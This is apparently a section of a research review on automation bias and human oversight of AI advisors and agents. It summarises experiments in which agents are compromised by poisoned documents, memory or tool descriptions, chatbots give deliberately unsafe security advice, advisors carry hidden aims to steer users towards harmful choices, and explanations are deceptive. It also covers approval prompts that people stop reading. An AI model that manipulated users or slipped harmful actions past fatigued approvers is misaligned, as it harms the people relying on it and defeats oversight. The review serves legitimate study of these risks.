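The low accuracy is roughly what copying would produce. One of the eighteen stored answers, a green turtle, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so someone who copied the advice every time would have scored about 6%. Another stored answer, that the football team wore white shirts with blue trim, partly matched the acceptable answer "white". When the advice appeared automatically beside each question, unpaid participants got 7.2% right.

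The groups with advice answered more questions than the others but got fewer right, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. This is stronger evidence of harm than the fall in "I don't know" responses, because a person with no idea about a film loses little by copying a guess, whereas someone who remembers the scene has evidence that the model lacks.

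Marcoccia and colleagues also tested financial incentives. In three of the experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money for declining. Under that rule, a person should answer only if they think they are more likely than not to be right. In the experiment that repeated the rule beside every question, people with access to advice got 16% of the questions right, got 76% wrong and declined 8%. That works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without access.

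In that experiment, money reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised accuracy among people with access to AI from about 11% to 16%. The researchers had predicted that access would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" responses, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

These gains are much smaller than those from pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's work. Feedback may therefore explain much of the improvement there. However, the tasks also differ, and motivation can help someone rework a puzzle but not recall a film they have never seen.

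### Could participants have known that the advisor was poor?

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong, so participants who deferred to it would answer incorrectly. They conclude that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but whether participants delegated sensibly depends on what they could have known about its reliability.

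Participants had little evidence of how accurate the advisor was, because the researchers never showed them the model's name or gave them feedback on their answers. They would have had to judge it by other chatbots they had used, which might have done quite well. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same questions in July 2026, all three failed the one about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* but were often right on the others. A participant who expected the advisor to be right three times in four would have expected to gain 5 cents per question by copying it. The average confidence of 76 out of 100 also fits that belief.

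Following the advisor was a reasonable policy in these experiments, but it failed when the advisor was worse than participants had reason to expect, and very few of them noticed. The results therefore don't show that participants reasoned badly. A clerk whose previously reliable assistant has been compromised is in much the same position.

A cautious user might have distrusted the answers because the questions were about obscure details. Asking again could also have given a clue, because the stored answers differed. For the pirate ship, they were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf.

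### Whether expertise protects

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested people on work from their own profession, unlike the experiments with puzzles and film trivia. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

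Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed-advice group received erroneous advice in only half of its cases. If its accuracy in the other half matched that of the unaltered-advice group, its accuracy in the cases with errors was about 62%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

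The training didn't make these physicians immune to flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. A 2026 successor by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 physicians to test a nudge, a light prompt meant to steer people without restricting them. All 72 had AI training, so this trial also lacked an untrained group.

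A study of radiologists provides better evidence about expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

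| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a manager watching them on an ordinary day would have had little reason to prefer the most experienced readers. The difference appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong. This experiment is also closer than most to the clerk's situation because the readers saw ten correct suggestions in a row, though that is a short record compared with months of use.

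Other medical studies had similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reported a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists in which more advanced training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), although the small sample makes the size of the effect uncertain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The people who benefit most from an advisor may therefore also be harmed most by its errors.

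Expertise probably protects people by giving them something to compare the advice with. An experienced radiologist can look at the mammogram again and see that the suggestion doesn't fit. An experienced clerk may find it odd that a supplier has changed banks, but experience doesn't tell the clerk who owns the new account, which is hard to check without a phone call. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, adds that people defer to an AI system more when its answer is harder to check independently.

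### What employees report about themselves

Surveys cover ordinary work, which these experiments do not. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked employees how they use AI in their jobs. Two in three said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI (66% and 56%, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*). The online survey ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. Gillespie and colleagues report that it drew 48,340 responses from 47 countries, including some from people who were not employees.

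The survey's 66% is a share of people, while Shaw and Nave's 79.8% is a share of wrong answers, so the two can't be compared directly. The survey's measure of complacent use also includes everyone who reports such behaviour even "rarely", so an employee who checks nearly everything but once pasted in an unread summary could count as complacent. On the other hand, the survey could miss some complacent use, because employees can report only the lapses and mistakes they know about. A clerk who remembers asking the assistant, for example, might sincerely report having checked.

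The survey agrees more closely with the experiments about who is at risk. Employees who trusted AI more reported less critical engagement with it, after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for knowledge of AI and other factors. The results for training were mixed. Among employees with AI training, 63% reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without it, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI. But trained employees were also more likely to say that they engaged critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%). The same person may do both, checking carefully on some days and not on others. Training wasn't randomly assigned, so the survey can't show that it caused either difference.

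### From the laboratory to the accounts office

The experiments are poor evidence of how often people would phone someone to check what an AI advisor told them. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked elsewhere. Their results mostly concern how well people judge an answer from the answer itself and what they already know, and a change of bank details shouldn't be checked that way.

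The stakes were also small, at 10 or 20 cents a question, and the physicians' patients were fictitious. A clerk handling £48,000 might take more care, as paid participants did. But the clerk also has other invoices waiting and has used the assistant for months, whereas participants in the puzzle and film experiments saw at most seven answers from an advisor they had not used before.

These experiments differ from everyday use most in how often the advisor is wrong. Researchers made the advisors wrong on about half the puzzles, nearly all the film questions and, for one group of physicians, half the cases. Current models make far fewer errors on everyday questions, so the total harm from unintentional errors should be much smaller. If people asked an assistant about everything and followed 80% of its wrong advice, one that errs once in 100 answers would mislead them about eight times in every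 1,000 answers, compared with about 400 times for one that is wrong half the time.

But the 80% might change, because users who rarely see an error could also catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. None of these experiments tested an advisor that had been right hundreds of times before it failed.

The errors also did not target anyone. Shaw and Nave chose at random which puzzles the chatbot would get wrong, and Step 3.5 Flash invented its film details without any purpose. Neither experiment shows how people would do against an attacker, who chooses when the advice will be wrong.

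## Experiments in which the AI advisor is turned against its user

In four experiments, researchers acted as the attacker by tampering with an office agent's data, swapping a helpful chatbot for a hostile one, giving an advisor a hidden aim, or having a fact-checking system argue for false claims.

### Nine office tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues tested what they call agent-mediated deception on 303 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most of them used AI systems often, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person used an agent built on GPT-4o for three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report, answering email, searching the web and comparing travel options.

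The researchers tampered with the agent in every task. In five, they altered a document or web page it read, in three they corrupted its memory, and in one they changed the description of a tool it used. Participants mostly saw an ordinary-looking answer with something wrong in it, such as a candidate with inflated qualifications, a depression score that was far too high, or an overstated fare for a rival taxi service. In trial runs, the tampering worked 98.9% of the time.

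Each participant received one of three warnings. The mildest was a notice shown once at the start, like a cookie banner. The second was a small reminder beside every answer. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped participants' work until they acknowledged it. A questionnaire then asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" and, if so, what it was.

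| Warning | Participants | Tasks | Tasks in which they noticed something odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 183 | 549 | 47 (8.6%) |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 180 | 36 (20.0%) |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 (25.0%) |

Far fewer could say what was wrong. The rate of correct identification was 2.7% after the one-time notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but their figures are consistent only as shares of tasks. The task counts above come from multiplying the number of participants in each group by three, and they match the paper's overall rate of 14.1% (128 of 909). Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. The per-task rate is still the relevant one for an attacker who needs to fool only one clerk on one occasion.

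The group sizes are a more serious problem. Random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 according to the paper's methods section, but the results use groups of 183, 60 and 60, with no explanation for the difference. If the extra people in the first group were not randomly assigned, the differences between warnings could partly reflect differences between people. Even if the numbers are right, the gap between the reminder and the alert (36 tasks against 45) is small enough that it could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that both did better than the one-time notice, but only 24% of the people who got that notice confirmed having seen it, so it was barely a warning.

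### What noticing means without an honest agent

No group in the experiment used an honest agent, so researchers can't tell how often people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. The answer "Unsure" also counted as noticing.

The experiment measured how often people raised an alarm during an attack but not how often they raised a false one. Suppose that people with an honest agent would have reported something odd in 4% of tasks after the one-time notice and in 15% with the alert. Their ability to tell an attack from honest behavior (*d′* in signal detection theory) would then be about 0.4 in both cases, and the alert would only have made them more suspicious of everything. The rise in correct identifications, from 2.7% to 17.2%, suggests that the alert did more than that, because people can't accurately describe an attack from a vague suspicion alone, but how much more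 depends on what information the alert contained.

The questionnaire may also have inflated the figures. In the paper's sample questionnaire, the question about whether anything seemed unusual comes shortly before one that reveals the manipulation. Participants filled in a questionnaire for each task, so by the second one they had probably learned what the researchers were looking for.

Noticing also counts only as skepticism in Blanchard and colleagues' sense, which is different from refusal. A participant could have noticed something odd about a candidate and still recommended hiring them, or rejected the candidate for an unrelated reason. In the email task, the agent sent private information to an outsider and deleted the messages by itself, so participants had no decision to get wrong. The 8.6% figure therefore does not mean that 91.4% of people did what an attacker wanted.

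### Where the alert helped

The alert's effect varied widely between tasks. The four below are the ones that Li and colleagues single out.

| Task | Noticed after one-time notice | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with cited sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort verification takes. A person can quickly reread a letter or open a search result, but checking an itinerary or an email's authenticity takes more effort, and an interruption doesn't provide the time or attention needed. The percentages are consistent with about 20 people per task in the alert group, which would mean that ten people noticed in the search task and three in the email task. With groups that small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73% for the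 search task and from 3% to 38% for the email task.

The paper didn't measure how long checking took, and the tasks also differed in how much evidence participants could find. The tampered cover letter contained an oddly spelled word that anyone could see. In the email task, the agent had deleted the evidence. The inflated fare looked like any other fare, and participants could have exposed it only by getting a price from the rival firm. Some of these checks may have been impossible using only what was on the screen.

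The clerk's problem is more like the inflated fare than the misspelled word. Given an alert that read "check these bank details", the clerk would go back to an invoice and an email that match. An alert to phone the number on file would at least direct the clerk to evidence the attacker hadn't supplied.

The experiment also favored the alert, which was never a false alarm because every task contained an attack. A finance department might see one attack in thousands of invoices, and an alert sensitive enough to catch it would probably interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

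### Experts, confidence and reassurance

Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with advanced IT or coding expertise did worse than other users. After the one-time notice, experts noticed something in 6.8% of tasks (14 of 207) and other users in 9.6% (33 of 342), a gap that chance could easily produce. Li and colleagues call the difference most dramatic in the coding tasks. In one of those, no expert noticed anything, while 8.1% of other users did. These percentages fit groups of roughly 22 experts and 37 other users, so the 8.1% is three people.

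The evidence that expertise did harm is therefore weak, but there is no sign that it helped either. Unlike a radiologist's experience with mammograms, IT skill does not help anyone spot an inflated fare. It should have helped with code, so the experts' poor results there are the more interesting part of the finding, if studies with larger groups confirm it.

People who were highly confident that they could spot problems in AI output noticed something in 8.0% of tasks, about the same as less confident people (8.9%). The paper's results on trust are harder to interpret. People who trusted the agent little during a task noticed something 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it more. But they rated their trust after the task, in the same questionnaire, and anyone who had spotted an error would naturally have given a lower rating. Trust was also measured before the experiment.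 In one analysis, people who noticed at least one attack had slightly lower scores on that measure (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), while another showed no difference in noticing between high and low scorers.

The basis people gave for their evaluation was a better sign of whether they noticed something. Those who reported using their own judgment did so in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 10.8% for everyone else. This is also self-reported after the fact, but it is consistent with the idea that people need something besides the agent's answer to compare it with.

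The paper also claims that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the medical attack as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. In the sample questionnaire, however, the severity question begins by disclosing the manipulation. Answers to such a question show how severe people think the attack is once they know about it, not whether they had the risk in mind while working.

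Participants who missed the deception often reported trusting the system more after seeing the persistent reminder or the alert, and one said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed every attack rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed one (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). This reaction is understandable, because a system that displays warnings appears to be monitored. In an organisation, a warning that people see but can't act on may therefore leave them less guarded than before.

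### A chatbot that turns hostile after three tasks

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) recorded both what people did with hostile advice and what they thought of it. They told 15 people who were not security professionals that an employer had sent them a new laptop for working at home, along with a chatbot trained to give security advice. Each person then set up a password, a firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and an automatic screen lock on a real Windows system accessed through a browser.

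For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version trained to give unsafe advice and plausible reasons for it. For example, it recommended a very short password on the grounds that long ones were outdated, and several antivirus programs running at once so that one could catch what another missed. The order of the topics rotated, so nine people received advice on each topic from the original chatbot and six from the unsafe one.

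Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. With so few participants, the true share of people who would follow all of it could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The paper also reports that participants completed 16 of the 30 hostile tasks on bad advice, but eight people following it twice and four following it once would make 20. The difference may come from tasks that people left in an unsafe state but did not consider finished, such as a disk they never encrypted.

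Participants' prior knowledge affected whether they trusted the chatbot's bad advice. Of the six told to turn off the screen lock, most rejected the advice and only one trusted the chatbot on that task. The risk is easy to picture, since a stranger could walk up to the open laptop. Four of six trusted the chatbot's advice to run two antivirus programs, which sounds safer than running one, and those who objected had already heard that it isn't. Passwords were an exception, because several participants ended up with short passwords or passwords made from names even though most people have heard the usual advice. Lit and colleagues suggest that people are so used to password rules changing that they took this for another change.

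Participants also judged the chatbot by whether its directions worked. When it sent them to the right menu, their trust tended to hold or rise, even if the setting it recommended there was a bad one. One participant disagreed with the advice to disable the screen lock but rated the chatbot more trustworthy than on the previous task, apparently because its directions to the setting were accurate. Another stopped trusting it after trying to follow its directions in the wrong program. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. Accurate directions to a setting don't show that the user should change it. An attacker can exploit such trust by keeping the easily tested parts of an answer correct and altering only the part the user can't test.

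No participant reported suspecting deception. Even people who rejected the advice treated it as a quirk. One thought the chatbot was trying to maximise the screen-lock time and "forgetting the security", and another took its last answers "with a grain of salt" but still called it potentially helpful. In a company, people who protected themselves like this without recognising an attack would have had no reason to alert anyone, and the chatbot would have gone on advising their colleagues.

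### Following advice without trusting it

People trusted the good chatbot in 34 of the 42 tasks for which Lit and colleagues could classify their trust, and the hostile one in only 11 of 28. They were right to trust the hostile chatbot less, but they still followed bad advice in completing at least 16 of the 30 hostile tasks.

Several participants described following advice they doubted. One, who had no experience with firewalls, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another disliked AI and said they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer, but opened the firewall on the chatbot's advice. A third pressed the chatbot for a good reason to use a weak password, didn't get one, and still chose a password made from the names of a person and a pet.

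One participant trusted the hostile chatbot but disregarded its advice that encryption was unnecessary, then asked how to encrypt the disk and did so.

The gap between trust and behaviour may be even wider than reported. When participants rated their trust at three out of five, the researchers used their comments and actions to classify them as trusting or distrusting. This makes the two measures agree more than they would have if the researchers had kept them separate.

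As Lee and See's account would suggest, distrust alone didn't stop people from relying on the chatbot, because they had no other way to finish the job. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. The instructions told them to configure the laptop "based on the advice" of the chatbot, and one participant said, "I trust it because I was told to use it". They also knew that researchers were observing them.

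For these reasons the experiment probably overstates how often people would follow such advice at home, where a search takes seconds. It may be more accurate for an employee whose company has told them to use the chatbot, who has no expertise in the subject and must finish the task. Lit and colleagues defend their design on these grounds, which seems fair. A clerk who doubts the assistant but has sixty invoices, a deadline and no obvious person to ask is in a similar position. Making that clerk more suspicious would achieve little unless the company also provided an easy way to act on the suspicion.

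The study has other limitations. Participants always used the good chatbot first, so the researchers can't separate the effect of hostile advice from the effects of tiredness or of three helpful answers. They lost the activity logs of three participants and relied on those people's own accounts. The good chatbot also made some mistakes, such as suggesting a screen-lock delay of up to 30 minutes, so the two versions differed less clearly than the researchers intended.

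### An advisor with a hidden aim

A randomised experiment with 233 people tested an advisor that had been set against its user by its own makers rather than by an outsider. Participants worked through three shopping decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or three emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one option that best suited the person described and three that were harmful in different ways. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to an advisor based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

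A third of the participants had a neutral advisor that tried to benefit them. Another third had an advisor with a hidden aim of steering them towards a particular harmful option. The rest had an advisor with the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often a participant's preferred choice got worse, meaning that they moved from the best option to a harmful one or from one harmful option to another.

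| Type of decision | Neutral advisor | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

People's choices sometimes got worse even with the neutral advisor, which was trying to help. When the advisor had a hidden aim, an additional 33 of every 100 shopping decisions got worse, as did an additional 29 or 30 of every 100 emotional decisions. For shopping, the odds that a participant would end up rating the hidden target above the best option were 5.2 times as high with the hidden aim as with the neutral advisor, and 8.0 times as high when the advisor also used the added tactics. For emotional decisions, the odds were 5.5 and 5.7 times as high, respectively.

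The list of tactics made no clear difference to the outcome. An ordinary language model given a goal was persuasive enough without it, so a vendor or attacker would need no expertise in psychology to get a similar effect.

Few participants noticed the manipulation. In the shopping decisions, signs of influence were mentioned by nobody in the neutral group, five of the 38 people whose advisor had a hidden aim, and eleven of the 38 whose advisor also had tactics. In the emotional decisions, at most one in ten people in any group noticed. Participants rated the manipulative advisors about as highly as the neutral one for soundness, information and personal fit, so a company that monitored its assistant through user ratings would probably also have missed the manipulation.

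Participants made hypothetical decisions, playing a person whose needs the researchers had written, choosing between unbranded products and spending no money. Their initial preferences were also fairly weak. In the shopping group whose advisor had a hidden aim, participants initially rated the best option 6.4 out of 10 and the harmful target 5.5, so modest persuasion could reverse the order. People may be harder to sway when a choice involves their own money or friends. But real products also come with persuasive marketing, and a real advisor would know far more about its user than these advisors learned from a short personality questionnaire.

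### False labels and the reasons given for them

A user who doubts an answer may ask the advisor to explain it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations that are also deceptive. Their 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. About half the feedback was deceptive, labeling true headlines false or false ones true. The researchers randomly assigned 300 participants to see a reason with each label and 289 to see only the label.

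An earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also covers trivia questions and gives the effects on that five-point scale. A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation had a smaller effect, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

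The titles of both versions emphasise a different result, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, and the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. It may be weak evidence about persuasion, because if people were already leaning the right way, an honest explanation could change their beliefs only a little, while a deceptive one could move them across most of the scale. The comparison with bare labels avoids this problem because both groups saw deceptive feedback and the researchers chose at random who got explanations.

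Scepticism about AI and reflective thinking did not offer much protection. People who trusted AI more were more susceptible to deceptive labels, but adding an explanation had about the same effect on people with high and low trust. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking did not reliably predict how much deceptive feedback affected people. After a deceptive explanation, people believed false headlines slightly more if they rated themselves as knowledgeable about them (0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible reason, though they had no objective measure of what people knew.

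People believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the AI's reason would not have established its conclusion even if the reason were true. For true headlines, the effect was not statistically reliable. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching logical reasoning could make people more resilient.

Checking the assistant's reasoning would help the clerk catch some false answers. If the assistant says that the bank details are valid because the invoice and the covering email agree, the clerk can see that this doesn't prove who owns the account. But if it says that the bank's register lists the supplier as the owner, the reasoning is sound, and the clerk can't tell from it that nobody looked at the register. A compromised advisor can give the second reason as easily as the first.

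### How far the experiments agree

The four experiments can't be combined into a single rate of deception, because they compare different things.

| Experiment | Comparison | Outcome | What participants could check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Three warnings, no honest agent | Whether they noticed something odd | The task's own documents |
| Lit and colleagues | The same people's earlier tasks with a good chatbot | Settings they chose | Their own knowledge |
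| Advisor with a hidden aim | A neutral advisor | Ratings of four options | Written descriptions of the options |
| Danry and colleagues | Honest feedback, and labels without reasons | Belief in headlines | Their own knowledge |

Only the last two studies used random assignment to isolate an effect of the deception, and both measured opinions instead of actions. The study by Lit and colleagues measured actions, but it had only 15 participants and no separate control group. The study by Li and colleagues involved the most realistic work but provided the weakest basis for estimating how much harm the attacks did. The models (GPT-3, GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3.2) are also well behind current ones. Newer models may be harder to compromise, but there is little reason to expect people to detect a compromised one more easily.

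Where researchers asked, few people identified the deception. Those who resisted it usually had something to compare the advice with, such as a visible error or a rule they already knew. General attitudes helped much less. In Li and colleagues' experiment, confidence didn't help, and in Lit and colleagues' experiment, low trust often didn't protect people. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, a deceptive explanation added about as much to the deception's effect on wary participants as on trusting ones.

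None of the four experiments required participants to make a check, such as a call to someone outside the conversation. Lit and colleagues' participants followed instructions they doubted, partly because their supposed employer had told them to. The same obedience might help a company that tells its clerks to phone the supplier whatever the AI assistant says, though a hostile assistant could tell the clerks that the call is unnecessary.

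## How people handle approval prompts from AI agents

Participants in the experiments described so far could choose whether to check anything. An approval prompt requires the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent continues. Most of the evidence about these prompts comes from coding agents, which write and run software on the user's computer, because programmers adopted agents early and the agents' makers can count every approval.

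### What a prompt assumes about its reader

An approval prompt can stop a harmful action only if it describes the action accurately and the user reads it and understands what the action would do.

Many users don't read permission requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

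Users who read an approval prompt may still not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of how agents handle files, attributed 31 of 290 problem reports partly to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. The prompts showed commands instead of their effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't display.

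The prompt may also mislead the user. When it shows the exact command, the user can see what will run, but any reasons given for it come from the agent. A prompt to pay the clerk's £48,000 invoice might show the attacker's account number beside a false statement that somebody had verified it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

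### Habituation to older warnings

Security researchers were studying habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt or warning, long before AI agents existed. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* describes how this happens in the brain, where neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings much less by the end, although the decline was slower when the warnings changed in appearance.

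*The Fog of Warnings* adds that people habituated to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. A coding agent makes this more likely because it requests permission for harmless and dangerous commands in the same box with the same buttons.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people catch a dangerous request among routine ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the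 vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested the same commands on Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a separate AI model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. That model blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

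| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to the software reviewer would have stopped very few additional commands in this experiment. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

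If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught six, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although with such small numbers the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Some commands probably look less dangerous than others to both people and software, so a person added as a second layer would help least with the commands that the first layer missed.

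The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like habituation, but habituation can't be the main reason for the low overall figure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Part of the decline could also come from differences between testers, since those who approve everything without reading get through more prompts in an hour and may be overrepresented among the later prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

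If the decline is real, asking more often can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with one system that refers five actions a day to a person and another that refers five hundred. If the person blocks 17% of dangerous actions when prompts are few and 5% when there are many, the first system would stop more dangerous actions even if it referred only a third of them.

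### Why the testers may have approved

A tester could have approved the command without reading it, read it without seeing the danger, or seen the danger and trusted the agent anyway. The experiment recorded only the decision, so it can't separate inattention from trust. An employer might help people who have stopped reading by showing them fewer prompts, but that wouldn't help someone who reads every word and believes the agent.

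The testers also had little reason to worry, since none of their own files or projects were at risk in the test environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People protecting their own company's database might well block more than 13.6%. But low stakes don't explain the decline during sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout.

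The test was also easier for the tester than a real attack would be. It altered the text of a single prompt, so nothing earlier in the session had prepared the tester to accept the command. A compromised advisor could spend several messages explaining why the command was necessary.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the figures to justify replacing prompts with auto mode as the default. It says auto mode lets the agent work for longer and that teams using it complete about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people can't safely approve a constant stream of actions. But he points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent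 confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### An experiment in which people blocked more

An independent, preregistered experiment had less discouraging results for human review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

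The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They may have been more careful than that figure suggests, because some overreach is welcome. All but four of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they blocked 68% of the other six actions.

Several differences could account for the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts rather than dozens, and the prompts named the data, recipient or amount involved in plain language. Participants only had to supervise the agent, while Anthropic's testers also had coding to do. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants were often reminded that they might need to refuse one.

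A second group of 44 people had help from an AI model, which let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The people blocked 53.9% of the overreach actions, no better than those who had no help. Claude Code's reviewer normally blocks an action itself instead of leaving the decision to the user, which may matter as much as its accuracy.

Yan asked the remaining 35 people to write standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer. When asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment,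 which weakens the comparison.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. In March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93% and called the underlying problem "approval fatigue". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, the AI search company, has also identified such fatigue as a core vulnerability.

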